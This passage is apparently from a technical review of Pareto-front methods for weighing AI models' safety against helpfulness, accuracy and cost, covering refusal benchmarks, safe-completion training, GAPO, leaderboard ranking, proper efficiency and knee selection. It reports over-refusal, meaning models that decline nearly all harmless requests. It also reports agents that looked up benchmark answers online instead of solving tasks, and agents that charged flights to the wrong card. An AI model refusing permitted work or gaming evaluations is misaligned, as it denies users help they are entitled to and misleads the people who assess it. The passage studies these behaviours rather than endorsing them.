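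Such ties at 100% are easier to reach on 47 dual-use prompts than on OR-Bench's 600 harmful ones, where only Claude 2.1 had a perfect score. Nothing comparable happens at the permissive end. Among the models that refused no benign prompts, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite refused slightly more dual-use prompts than the others, which makes it one of only four non-dominated models.

Refusal counts also do not show what the answers contain. Nine of the 18 leading models (the count excludes Llama 3.3 70B) refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts but gave partial answers to at least 10% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's share of partial answers was 64.3%. Some partial answers may be harmless background information with a warning, while others may contain most of what the user asked for. Weidener and colleagues did not grade the content of these answers, so neither the refusal rate nor J can distinguish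 between the two kinds.

### Safe completions: grading the answer

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed its safety training to base rewards on the content of the answer instead of on whether the model refused. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on the apparent intent of the request, so it could answer a technical question in full and refuse the same question when the wording sounded more suspicious.

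In the first stage of the new training, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without risky detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, each response gets a score from 0 to 1 for safety and another for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two. Helpfulness includes indirect help, so a refusal with good alternatives can still earn a reward.

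These invented scores for five responses to one risky request show the effect of multiplying:

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.40 |
| General answer without risky detail | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.60 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.63 |
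| Full answer with a severe violation | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

A product gives both extremes a score of zero, whereas a sum would give each a full point. A product can also select compromises that a weighted sum cannot, such as the balanced solution at (0.45, 0.45) from the first section, whose product is 0.20.

Yuan and colleagues aim to maximise helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", but the product does not fully enforce those constraints. In the table, a minor violation scores slightly higher than the best fully safe answer because the gain in helpfulness outweighs the safety penalty. A strict constraint would give every violation a safety score of zero.

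Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the models' answers within two pairs of models, using 2,000 real user prompts about illicit behaviour. The models in the controlled pair had the same design and differed only in their safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways.

| Model | Rated safe | Rated more helpful than the other in its pair |
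|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

An AI grader gave similar results on about 9,000 prompts. In the controlled pair, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. On a four-point scale, helpfulness rose slightly for benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point for malicious ones.

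Much of that last gain comes from more informative refusals, because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, safety advice 2 points and a useful alternative 3. Such refusals are worth having, but they do not mean that the model refuses fewer harmless requests. *ALTSTEER* (2026) deliberately separates the two effects by making refusals more constructive without moving the boundary between refusal and compliance. This could raise a helpfulness score without changing J.

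The unsafe answers also became less harmful, which a binary safety score would not show. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking.

Training can find models beyond the best ones known so far, but it can't move the true Pareto front, which depends on which models are feasible, not on which ones exist. In the human ratings, the safe-completion model in the controlled pair is ahead of its partner on both objectives, so the change is more than a trade of safety for helpfulness. But the pair includes only one refusal-trained model, and a stricter or looser version of it might have done better. Showing that the known front moved would require several models of each kind. The safe-completion model was also slightly less safe than its partner on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour,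 although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor.

### GAPO: improving both objectives at each step

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares whole Pareto fronts. Its method, GAPO, changes how training combines the objectives instead of changing the rewards.

Each objective has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would improve that objective fastest. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) takes the shortest weighted average of these gradients. A small step in that direction improves every objective, unless the average has length zero. In that case, no direction improves them all, the model is called *Pareto stationary*, and training stops.

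MGDA tends to follow the objective with the smallest gradient, which is often the one that needs the least improvement. GAPO first divides each gradient by its length or its squared length. With two objectives, dividing by length makes the gradients equally long, so the shortest weighted average always gives each a weight of one half.

GAPO's stopping rule, Pareto stationarity, does not exclude degenerate solutions. If a model has the highest possible harmlessness score because it refuses everything, no step can raise that score, so the model is Pareto stationary. However, GAPO shouldn't need to give up helpfulness during training, because it starts from a usable model and looks for steps that improve both objectives.

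Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows some of the results on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety-related prompts. The first two columns are reward scores with no fixed range.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses | Plain average of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% | 2.06 |
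| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% | −1.12 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% | 2.92 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% | 3.42 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% | 6.64 |
| GAPO, divided by length | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% | 7.70 |

The model trained only on harmlessness refuses most of the prompts. It is still non-dominated, and its plain average score is higher than the starting model's. GAPO's model dominates the starting model, Safe RLHF and MGDA, but it doesn't dominate either of the models trained on a single objective.

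Li, Zhang and colleagues have weaker evidence of exaggerated safety than their paper suggests. They write that Safe RLHF, which maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, often makes models overly cautious, but in their own experiment the share of harmless responses fell slightly and helpfulness rose. They suspect that the starting model already nearly met the limit, so training soon put little weight on harmlessness.

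GAPO was not tested on an over-refusal benchmark such as OR-Bench. The best evidence comes from a second dataset, which has separate prompts for testing helpfulness. On those prompts, training only on harmlessness lowered the helpfulness score from 5.75 to −2.53, while GAPO raised it to 12.56. This suggests that GAPO did not make the model too cautious, but the score does not measure how often the model refuses. The reward models used for scoring were also used in training, so high scores could partly reflect flaws in them. As a separate check, GPT-4o compared the trained models with the starting model on 129 ordinary prompts and 83 designed to provoke harmful answers, and GAPO did well on both sets.

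To compare fronts, the researchers trained a version called P-GAPO, which lets the user choose the weights on the normalised gradients. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 and trained ordinary weighted-sum models with the same weights. P-GAPO mostly did better at 0.4 and 0.6, and the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. For this one base model, P-GAPO therefore extended the middle of the known front but not its ends, which is useful because few users want the ends. However, changing the weight still moves the model along the front, and a developer can still choose a weight that leads to over-refusal.

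## Leaderboards ranked by Pareto front

A leaderboard that ranks models by one score hides how they did on everything else. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) proposed ranking systems by successive Pareto fronts instead, sorted as in NSGA-II. All systems on the first front share first place, those on the second share second place, and so on.

### Random answers in first place

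Schuff and colleagues tried this ranking on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. A system receives a question and parts of ten Wikipedia articles, and must give an answer and select the supporting sentences as its explanation. For one question, about the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi, a good explanation needs a sentence that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari and another that gives the desert's area.

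The researchers compared ten real systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard with five synthetic ones that they made from the answer key. The synthetic systems gave:

- correct answers with the correct supporting sentences
- correct answers with every sentence from the ten articles
- correct answers with random sentences
- random answers with the correct supporting sentences
- random answers with random sentences

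They ranked the 15 systems once on more than a dozen automatic scores, most of which measure overlap with the answer key, and once on human judgements. For the human ranking, 75 paid participants, five per system, each judged one system on 25 questions. The six measures were the explanation's usefulness, its consistency with the answer, the answer's correctness, the system's usability, mental effort and time per question.

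| System | Average automatic score | Front, automatic scores | Front, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, correct sentences | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| AMGN (real) | 0.76 | 2 | 2 |
| HGN (real) | 0.74 | 3 | 1 |
| Text-CAN (real) | 0.70 | 4 | 1 |
| SAE (real) | 0.67 | 5 | 2 |
| GRN (real) | 0.64 | 5 | 2 |
| IRC (real) | 0.62 | 3 | 1 |
| Correct answers, every sentence | 0.53 | 2 | 2 |
| Random answers, correct sentences | 0.30 | 2 | 1 |
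| Correct answers, random sentences | 0.29 | 3 | 3 |
| Random answers, random sentences | 0.01 | 7 | 2 |

The system that gives random answers with correct supporting sentences is useless for answering questions, but on the automatic scores it reached the second front, above eight of the ten real systems. It selects supporting sentences perfectly, so only the full answer key can dominate it, and no system can once the answer key is removed as the first front. A plain average would have ranked it behind all nine real systems that had a full set of scores.

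On the human ratings, the same system was on the first front with the answer key and six real systems, while four real systems were on the second front. Its usability rating was 0.21, compared with 0.87 for AMGN on the second front, so it must have done well on another measure. That may have been time or mental effort, because people can quickly reject a wrong answer when the correct evidence is next to it.

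A system on a higher front isn't necessarily better than every system below it. Some system on the first front dominates AMGN, but it need not be the random-answer system. Schuff and colleagues overlook this when they write that IRC's place on the first front means its strengths dominate the systems in the other ranks.

### The case for ranking by fronts

The method needs no weights and works with ratings on any scale. Schuff and colleagues also argue that using varied scores discourages developers from over-optimising one, since the others would probably fall. They cite research in which managers made better decisions when their pay depended on several measures. But a manager loses pay when one measure falls, while a system with the best score on one objective stays on the first front however far its other scores fall.

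The researchers accept that developers could exploit this by optimising a single metric. They reply that a remarkable system would create its own new front, which single-metric improvements could not easily disturb. The answer key did this on the automatic scores. But to create a new front, a system must dominate every member of the current first front, including any extreme ones. To push the random-answer system down a rank, a real system would have to select every supporting sentence perfectly. One degenerate entry can therefore stop a much better system from holding first place alone.

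They also don't regard a shared first place as a real limitation, because no system on a front is worse than the others on it. That is true only in the sense that none of them dominates another. A user choosing between the answer key and random answers, for example, would not consider them equal.

They rightly advise adding scores only when there are enough systems to compare, since otherwise every system can end up on the same front. Eight of the 15 systems shared first place, compared with about 13 expected from the recursion given earlier if the six human ratings had been independent. With only five participants per system, some of those eight may be there by chance, since random errors in the ratings make it harder for one system to beat another on all six.

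### Chatbot arenas

In a chatbot arena, a user sends a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) computes Pareto fronts from the logged votes of three arenas, treating each kind of prompt as an objective. The text arena has five objectives: general, code, maths, creative writing and instruction following. The search arena has nine, such as factual lookup and recommendations, and the vision arena has eight, such as captioning and homework.

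A model's score on an objective is its *Borda score*, the average of its win rates against each of the other models. The method's theory assumes that each model has a hidden strength θ on each objective and that model i beats model j with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))). Under this assumption, ranking the models by Borda score gives the same order as ranking them by hidden strength, so the Pareto front is also the same.

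Shan and colleagues use a stricter form of dominance, in which a model leaves the front only if another beats it on every objective. When scores tie, this keeps more models than the usual rule. A model scoring (1.00, 0.03) would not remove the invented model C, at (1.00, 0.02). The researchers argue that a user who cares only about the tied objective has no performance reason to discard either model. Exact ties are rare among average win rates, so the choice of rule probably makes little difference in large arenas.

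Human votes are expensive, so their algorithm spends them on the models whose status is hardest to settle:

1. For every undecided model and every objective, collect votes against randomly chosen opponents and update the Borda scores.
2. Work out how clear each undecided model's status is. For a model that another dominates, this is the dominating model's smallest lead on any objective.
3. If the clearest case exceeds a margin of error, accept that model onto the front or reject it, and repeat this step with the remaining models.
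4. When no case is clear enough, collect about four times as many votes per score, which halves the margin of error, and continue.

With the paper's settings, the algorithm has at least a 95% chance of finding the whole front correctly. In the experiments, it drew votes from the logs with replacement and found the logged front in every trial. On the text arena it needed 87 million draws on average, compared with 1,436 million for a version that keeps sampling every model. The log contains only 73,135 votes for these models, so the experiment shows that the algorithm recovers the front in the log, but not that the log has enough votes to identify the true front.

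The table compares the fronts with the sizes expected if the scores were independent, again by the earlier recursion.

| Arena | Models | Objectives | Expected front, independent scores | Actual front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 35 | 5 | 21.5 | 3 |
| Vision | 12 | 8 | 11.6 | 3 |
| Search | 8 | 9 | 7.9 | 5 |

The three models on the text front, based on votes collected up to July 2025, are versions of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Gemini beat every other model on general, code and maths prompts, so the front for those three objectives had only one member. All three models were on the front when the objectives were code, maths and instruction following, so the other two must have matched or beaten Gemini at instruction following.

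### Why correlated scores keep the front small

Correlated scores make dominance more common. If all the objectives ranked the models identically, the front would have one member. Suppose scores on five objectives are normally distributed and every pair of objectives has the same correlation. The chance that one of two random models beats the other on all five is 6% with no correlation, 33% with a correlation of 0.5 and about 70% with a correlation of 0.9.

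Arena scores probably correlate strongly because the same kind of vote produces all of them. Users tend to vote against a refusal or a careless answer on any kind of prompt, so a model that often gives such answers loses on every objective. Correlation also affected the HotpotQA results. The automatic scores separated the 15 systems into seven fronts and the human ratings into only three, although there were more automatic scores than human ratings. Many of the automatic scores nearly duplicate each other. For instance, four measure the overlap between a system's answer and the correct one in slightly different ways.

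Pareto ranking therefore narrows the field most when the objectives hardly conflict. In that case an average would usually identify much the same leaders.

Random error weakens the correlation between scores and makes the front larger. Each score in the text arena is based on about 840 votes on average, which gives a standard error of roughly 1.7 percentage points. In the closest case, a difference of only 0.44 points determines whether a model is on the text front. Each score in the search arena is based on about 120 votes, so some of the five models on its front may be there by chance.

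The text front also depends on how ties are counted. The main analysis leaves out votes for a tie or for "both bad", which make up 27.5% of the votes on the 35 text models. When Shan and colleagues counted each as half a win for both models, MiniMax-M1 joined the text front. When they fitted a statistical model of ties instead, MiniMax-M1 joined and ChatGPT-4o dropped out. The search and vision fronts stayed the same.

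### Counting wins under random weights

A Pareto front doesn't rank the models on it, so a user still has to choose among them. In Steinle's simulation of 1,000 random models, described earlier, 30 candidates remained. His test of which front members ever come first under random weights is part of *preference sampling*, a ranking method that scores every model by the share of random draws of weights in which it comes first. The draws imitate a panel of people with different priorities, each voting for one model.

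The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. It has one parameter per objective, and an objective's average weight is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. If every parameter is 1, all combinations of weights are equally likely. Larger parameters make the weights vary less around their averages.

This method removes members of the front that don't win under any sampled weights and orders the rest by how many of the imagined users would choose them. The table shows six of the 21 models on TrustLLM, with all parameters set to 1, next to their ranking by average score.

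| Model | Rank by average | Average score | Share of draws won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 80.6% | 44.9% |
| ERNIE | 2 | 75.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 3 | 71.2% | 18.9% |
| Mixtral | 6 | 65.3% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 60.2% | 13.2% |
| Open-Assistant | 17 | 40.9% | 9.8% |

Preference sampling does not remove degenerate solutions. Open-Assistant, which is best on fairness but worst on truthfulness and machine ethics, won almost a tenth of the draws, while ERNIE, which has the second-best average, won none. A model gets credit only when it ranks first, so one that is a close second under nearly all weights gets no credit. Steinle acknowledges that the method may penalise frequent runners-up.

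ERNIE's score of zero also depends on how he applied the method. TrustLLM divides its six characteristics into 31 narrower ones, and he counted wins at both levels. On safety, ERNIE and Llama 3 8B have nearly equal averages, 69.3% and 70.8%, but counting wins on the narrower characteristics turned these into 10.7% and 43.1%. If he had used the average for each characteristic instead, ERNIE would come first when safety and privacy each have half the weight. The finding that only five models on the TrustLLM front ever win therefore results partly from counting wins at both levels.

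The choice of parameters can change which model ranks first. With all six parameters at 1, GPT-4 leads on TrustLLM. Raising the privacy parameter to 2 increases privacy's average weight from 17% to 29%, and Llama 2 takes the lead with 44.0% of the draws. Llama 2 wins 87.4% of the draws when the privacy parameter is 5, and 99.3% when it is 10. When Steinle favoured fairness instead, Open-Assistant ranked first for trustworthiness, with 74.0% of the draws.

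Steinle presents this sensitivity as an advantage over averaging, which it is for users who know roughly what they want. But the parameters serve as weights, and someone still has to justify them. A user who favours fairness probably also expects true answers, but sampling weights provides no way to require a minimum level of truthfulness.

Dropping models that are not best under any weighting may also lose less than their number suggests. *Which Model for Which Role?* (2026) studies how to assign language models to roles in an agent workflow, with quality and cost as the objectives. On a HotpotQA workflow, only six of the 15 assignments on the front were best under some weighting. Keeping just those six reduced the hypervolume by 0.00066, and on all eight benchmarks, keeping only the assignments that were best under some weighting preserved more than 99.9% of it. Most of the dropped assignments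 were close to the ones that remained, although one was about 0.07 away on scales from 0 to 1.

### Accuracy against cost

Cost and accuracy often conflict, so a Pareto front can show buyers good options that would rank lower on accuracy alone. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compares nine models on nine agent benchmarks, which cover coding, web navigation, science and customer service, and plots accuracy against both dollar cost and the number of tokens used. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27%, but many buyers would prefer o4-mini because it cost about a fifth as much.

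An agent that stops immediately would also be on the Pareto front of this plot. It would solve nothing, but it would stay on the front unless another agent solved something at no cost. Price changes can also alter the front, even if every model stays the same. In September 2025, a million output tokens cost $75 from Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.40 from Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a large price cut could move a model onto the front measured in dollars without affecting the front measured in tokens.

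An agent's accuracy and cost may also not show how it reached its score. Kapoor and colleagues used language models to inspect the agents' logs and found that some agents had searched for the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. Others had charged flights to the wrong credit card. An agent that looks up answers can be both accurate and cheap, so it could dominate agents that solve the task.

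In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) report an inaccurate model that stays on the front because it uses few tokens. They tested language models on 14 simple tasks, such as adding, sorting and finding an average, and recorded accuracy and the average number of tokens per answer. Of the 39 models in their main results, seven are non-dominated on these two objectives. The table shows those seven and three others.

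| Model | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Dominated? | Overthinking Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.2% | 329 | no | 0.930 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.9% | 339 | yes | 0.927 |
| GPT-4o | 87.6% | 291 | no | 0.918 |
| Phi-4 | 78.9% | 379 | yes | 0.863 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.4% | 251 | no | 0.848 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 73.3% | 216 | no | 0.836 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.2% | 6,066 | yes | 0.352 |
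| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.2% | 186 | no | 0.705 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 40.8% | 140 | no | 0.568 |
| Phi-3-mini (128k) | 35.8% | 89 | no | 0.566 |

Phi-3-mini gets nearly two thirds of these simple problems wrong, but it uses the fewest tokens, so no other model dominates it. GPT-4.1 gets 89.9% right but is not on the Pareto front, because GPT-4.1-mini is 0.3 percentage points more accurate and uses ten fewer tokens.

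The last column is Srivastava and colleagues' own ranking, in which higher is better. For each task, they convert the token count to an efficiency between 0 and 1, where 1 is the lowest average count of any model on any task and 0 is the highest. They then take the harmonic mean of accuracy A and efficiency E, 2AE/(A + E), and average the results across tasks. A harmonic mean stays low if either value is low. For example, an accuracy of 1.0 with an efficiency of 0.1 gives 0.18, whereas the ordinary mean is 0.55.

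This score puts GPT-4.1-mini first and Phi-3-mini well down the list, which is better than ranking by the Pareto front. But Phi-3-mini still ranks above Phi-4-reasoning, which is twice as accurate. Whether that is right depends on how saving tokens should be weighed against avoiding wrong answers, and the score fixes that trade-off without the user's input.

The exchange rate also depends on which other models are in the comparison. The models with the longest answers average thousands of tokens, so the 239-token difference between Phi-3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini changes efficiency by less than 0.04. If the leaderboard left out every model averaging more than 450 tokens, a rough calculation from the averages in the main results gives GPT-4.1-mini an efficiency of 0.30 and a score of 0.45. Phi-3-mini would score 0.53 and rank above it.

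## Limits on how much one objective may cost another

The standard defence of Pareto methods is that they only remove dominated options, and a person then chooses from the rest according to their preferences. On this view, a model like Phi-3-mini does no harm on the front, because anyone who needs correct answers will choose another model. Boehmer and Wittmann (2025), in *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization*, describe this two-step process as a canonical approach. Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023), in *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, give a good reason for it: the more complex a problem is, the less likely people are to know their preferences before they see the possible trade-offs.

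Leaving the choice among Pareto-optimal models to the user works when there are few models and someone compares them. Harada, Alba and Luque (2026), in *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models*, measured the accuracy, running time, memory use and energy use of six small language models and found that none was best on all four. A person can compare six models, and a phone maker may reasonably want a different one from a desktop user.

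### When nobody reads the menu

In evolutionary search and in training methods such as ParetoPO, software selects which candidates to keep or reinforce long before anyone sees a Pareto front. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp add that real-time systems often cannot wait for a person to choose, even when there are few objectives.

When people don't know how to weigh the objectives, a formula has to choose, and different formulas often choose different solutions. In *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, Ignatov (2026) applied eight selection rules to 96 published fronts that plot the error of AI models against one resource, such as computation. On a typical front, the eight rules chose five different models, and the choice that used the most of the resource used 19 times as much as the one that used the least. With one rule, changing the unit, for example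 from seconds to milliseconds, changed the choice on 94 of the 96 fronts. Such disagreement makes it hard to call mathematical methods impartial, as *Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation* (2023) does, although they are consistent, as it also argues.

A Pareto front can also contain too many solutions. Osika and colleagues note that a problem with five objectives can have hundreds, and that even three or four objectives can be overwhelming. According to *Knee Point Identification Based on Trade-Off Utility* (2020), people make worse decisions when they have too many alternatives.

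One remedy is to show a short list of solutions, but the usual ways of choosing the list can favour degenerate ones. Boehmer and Wittmann compare three measures of how good a list is. All three define the distance between two solutions as the sum of their differences on all objectives. The table applies each measure to the four non-dominated models from the first section, when the list has room for two models.

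| Measure | What the list should achieve | Models listed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformity | The two closest members are as far apart as possible | C and D |
| Coverage | No omitted model is far from a listed one | A and C |
| Directed coverage | No omitted model is much better than the nearest listed one, counting only the objectives on which it is better | B and D |

Every list includes C, which refuses almost everything, or D, which is the least safe. Selecting for uniformity keeps both, and Boehmer and Wittmann prove that making a listed extreme more extreme never removes it from the list, so C would stay even if its helpfulness fell from 0.02 to zero. Directed coverage, which they propose, does better here because C is only 0.05 safer than B and is therefore nearly redundant under that measure.

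### Proper efficiency

Another remedy is to remove solutions with terrible exchange rates before anyone, or any formula, makes a choice. The classic definition comes from Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*. When higher scores are better, a Pareto-optimal solution u is *properly efficient* if there is a number M > 0 that meets this condition: for every objective i and every feasible solution v with vᵢ > uᵢ, there is an objective j with vⱼ < uⱼ and

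(vᵢ − uᵢ)/(uⱼ − vⱼ) ≤ M.

The fraction is the loss on objective i per unit gained on objective j when u is chosen over v. A solution u is properly efficient if some fixed limit M holds for every alternative v.

Geoffrion gives an example of a solution that fails his condition. The two objectives to maximise are x² and −x³, where x cannot be negative. The solution x = 0 is Pareto-optimal because every other x scores lower on the second objective. Moving to x = 0.01 gains 0.0001 on the first objective and loses 0.000001 on the second, a ratio of 100 to one. At x = 0.001 the ratio is 1,000 to one, and it keeps growing as x approaches zero, so no M is large enough to bound it.

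This definition removes very little. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* explains that, with two objectives, a point is properly efficient where the slope of the front is finite and not zero. On the steep test front from the first section, only the two end points fail. The point at (0.0001, 0.656) passes with M = 729, although few users would accept that rate. Geoffrion shows that if the objectives are continuous and concave and the feasible set is closed and convex, any solution the definition removes has properly efficient solutions with scores arbitrarily close to its own.

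Geoffrion's definition removes no non-dominated models from a finite set. Each rival that beats such a model on one objective loses to it on another, so every exchange rate is finite. Because there are finitely many rivals, the largest rate can serve as M. *Approximations for Pareto and Proper Pareto solutions and their KKT conditions* (2019) points out that the definition guarantees only that a bound exists. For the definition to be a useful filter, someone must choose a cap in advance.

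### Choosing a cap

For each non-dominated model in the five-model example, the table shows the alternative that gives it the worst exchange rate.

| Model | Alternative | Given up | Gained | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.05 safety | 0.08 helpfulness | 0.6 |
| B | A | 0.08 helpfulness | 0.05 safety | 1.6 |
| C | B | 0.78 helpfulness | 0.05 safety | 15.6 |
| D | A | 0.50 safety | 0.09 helpfulness | 5.6 |

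A cap of 10 removes C. A cap of 5 also removes D and leaves A and B, the two models most users would want. A cap of 1 leaves only A, and a cap of 0.5 removes all four models.

A cap is closely related to a limit on weights. Geoffrion proved that any solution with the highest weighted sum is properly efficient if all the weights are positive. With two objectives, the larger weight divided by the smaller can serve as M. Model C ranks first only when safety has more than 15.6 times the weight of helpfulness, and 15.6 is also its exchange rate. A developer who sets a cap of 10 therefore rules out weights more unequal than 10 to 1, without having to choose among the others.

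The OR-Bench scores from the section on refusals provide a test on real models. The next table shows the results of the same calculation for the six non-dominated models listed there, in percentage points of harmful requests refused and hard harmless requests answered.

| Model | Alternative | Given up | Gained | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 Turbo | 31.1 | 0.5 | 62 |
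| Claude 2.1 | Llama 2 13B | 8.8 | 0.3 | 29 |
| Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 Turbo | 78.3 | 3.2 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | 11.6 | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | 6.0 | 11.6 | 0.5 |

A cap of 10 on the exchange rate works well, since it removes the three models that refused the most harmless requests and keeps the other three. But a cap of 50 would remove Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused 43.8% of the hard harmless requests, and keep Claude 2.1, which refused 99.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's exchange rate is so high because its lead over GPT-4 Turbo on harmful requests is only about three requests out of 600. When two models nearly tie on one objective, random error can change the exchange rate greatly.

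Geoffrion's condition is easier to meet with more than two objectives, because u needs an acceptable rate on only one of the objectives where it is better. Suppose the developer adds brevity as a third objective, on which C scores 1.00 because refusals are short and the others score 0.20. Choosing C over B gives up 0.78 of helpfulness but also gains 0.80 of brevity, a rate of about 1. C then passes any cap above 1.2.

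Giovannelli and colleagues use a stricter version that limits the rate for every pair of objectives. The rate of 15.6 between helpfulness and safety still counts under this version, so a cap of 10 removes C. But this version may also reject a good model because an alternative is only slightly worse on one objective, even if that alternative is disastrous on another.

### End points that are not extreme

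Exchange rates between objectives are simple to calculate for a list of finished models, but harder during a search, when some solutions haven't been found yet. *Towards multiobjective optimization and control of smart grids* (2019) calls the bound on these rates "essential information for a decision maker", but it could not be calculated explicitly because the scores came from an optimisation routine and had no formula.

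Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp avoid this problem by setting the limit first. They call a solution *L-practically properly efficient* if it meets Geoffrion's condition with some M no greater than a chosen number L. The *non-extreme* end point for an objective is the qualifying solution with the best score on that objective. In the five-model example with L = 10, the end point for safety is B instead of C, and the end point for helpfulness remains D. With L = 5, the end points are B for safety and A for helpfulness.

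Giving a single objective all the weight finds an ordinary end point. Geometrically, this moves a line perpendicular to that objective's axis as far as it can go while still touching a feasible solution. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp rotate the line by a small angle, which gives the other objectives a little weight. With two objectives and an angle α, the ratio of the weights is 1 to tan α, which is about 19 to 1 at 3° and about 5.7 to 1 at 10°.

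The full method has three steps:

1. Optimise each objective alone and record how each resulting end point scores on all the objectives.
2. For each objective, take the best and worst of these scores and rescale the objective so that they become 0 and 1.
3. For each objective, optimise a weighted sum of the rescaled scores, using the rotated weights.

This takes two optimisations per objective. The new end points define a box in the space of scores, and a search can skip everything outside it.

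The method needs the rescaling in step 2. The researchers first tested it on a three-objective problem whose feasible scores form a sphere. With an angle of 10°, it removed only the very steep and very flat parts of the front. They then stretched the second objective by a factor of three and the third by nine. The same angle now also removed useful parts of the front unless the објectives were rescaled, in which case the result matched the first test.

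Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp's main example is a heating, ventilation and air-conditioning controller with three objectives. An angle of 3° kept the rate L below 20. Of the 1,520 solutions they had already calculated along the front, only 186 were inside the new box. The best score on each objective hardly changed. They conclude that more than 87% of the earlier calculations were wasted. This is fair for anyone who would never accept a rate near 20, but the researchers chose that limit themselves. They leave for later work whether a controller performs better when it chooses from the smaller region.

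### Knee solutions

When nobody is available to choose a solution, many automatic methods look for a *knee*, one where a small gain on any objective would require a large loss on another. A common method draws a line through the end points of the front, or a plane when there are three objectives, and picks the solution farthest from it.

Extreme end points can make this method fail. In the heating example, the plane through the ordinary end points produced negative weights for two of the three costs, so the method rewarded increases in those two. The "knee" it found was a dominated solution. Setting the negative weights to zero would have returned one of the end points instead of the balanced compromise that a knee should be. When Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp used the non-extreme end points, all three weights were positive and the result was balanced.

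A milder case occurs in the five-model example, where A and B are almost equally far from the line through C and D, with A slightly farther. If C's helpfulness fell from 0.02 to zero, B would become the knee. A change in a model nobody would use could therefore decide which of two good models an automatic system picks.

Giovannelli and colleagues repeat Deb and Gupta's older criticism that most methods return points in the middle of the front, whether or not the trade-off there is special. On a front that bulges only slightly, the point farthest from the line is still somewhere in the middle, but moving away from it sacrifices little. Giovannelli and colleagues base their definition of a knee on Geoffrion's bound. They take each solution's worst exchange rate over all alternatives and all pairs of objectives, and the knee is the solution with the lowest worst rate. In the five-model example,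 the knee is A, with a rate of 0.6, and C's helpfulness score does not affect the result.

The bound also shows whether the knee is a better compromise than the other solutions. Switching from A to any other model loses at least 1.6 units for each unit gained. On a straight front where the two scores always add up to 1, every solution has a worst rate of exactly 1, so none is a better compromise than the others.

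A knee defined this way can also be at the edge of the front, as it was in four of the eight cases that Giovannelli and colleagues plotted. These knees fit the definition, but choosing the knee therefore does not always avoid extreme solutions. In one case, two versions of the method found knees near different edges. The method also assumes that the objectives are smooth and, in its basic form, convex, though the researchers acknowledge that many machine-learning losses are not convex. For neural networks, the definition is therefore easier to apply to a list of trained models than during training.

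Some researchers still choose knees by eye. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) compares neural networks on error and speed, and picks a network near the knee of each front by hand. The paper explains that automatic methods are sensitive to noise, and that the fronts differed too much in shape and scale for a single rule. Manual selection is sensible for a few fronts, but it relies on the human judgment that automatic selection was supposed to replace.

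### What an exchange rate leaves out

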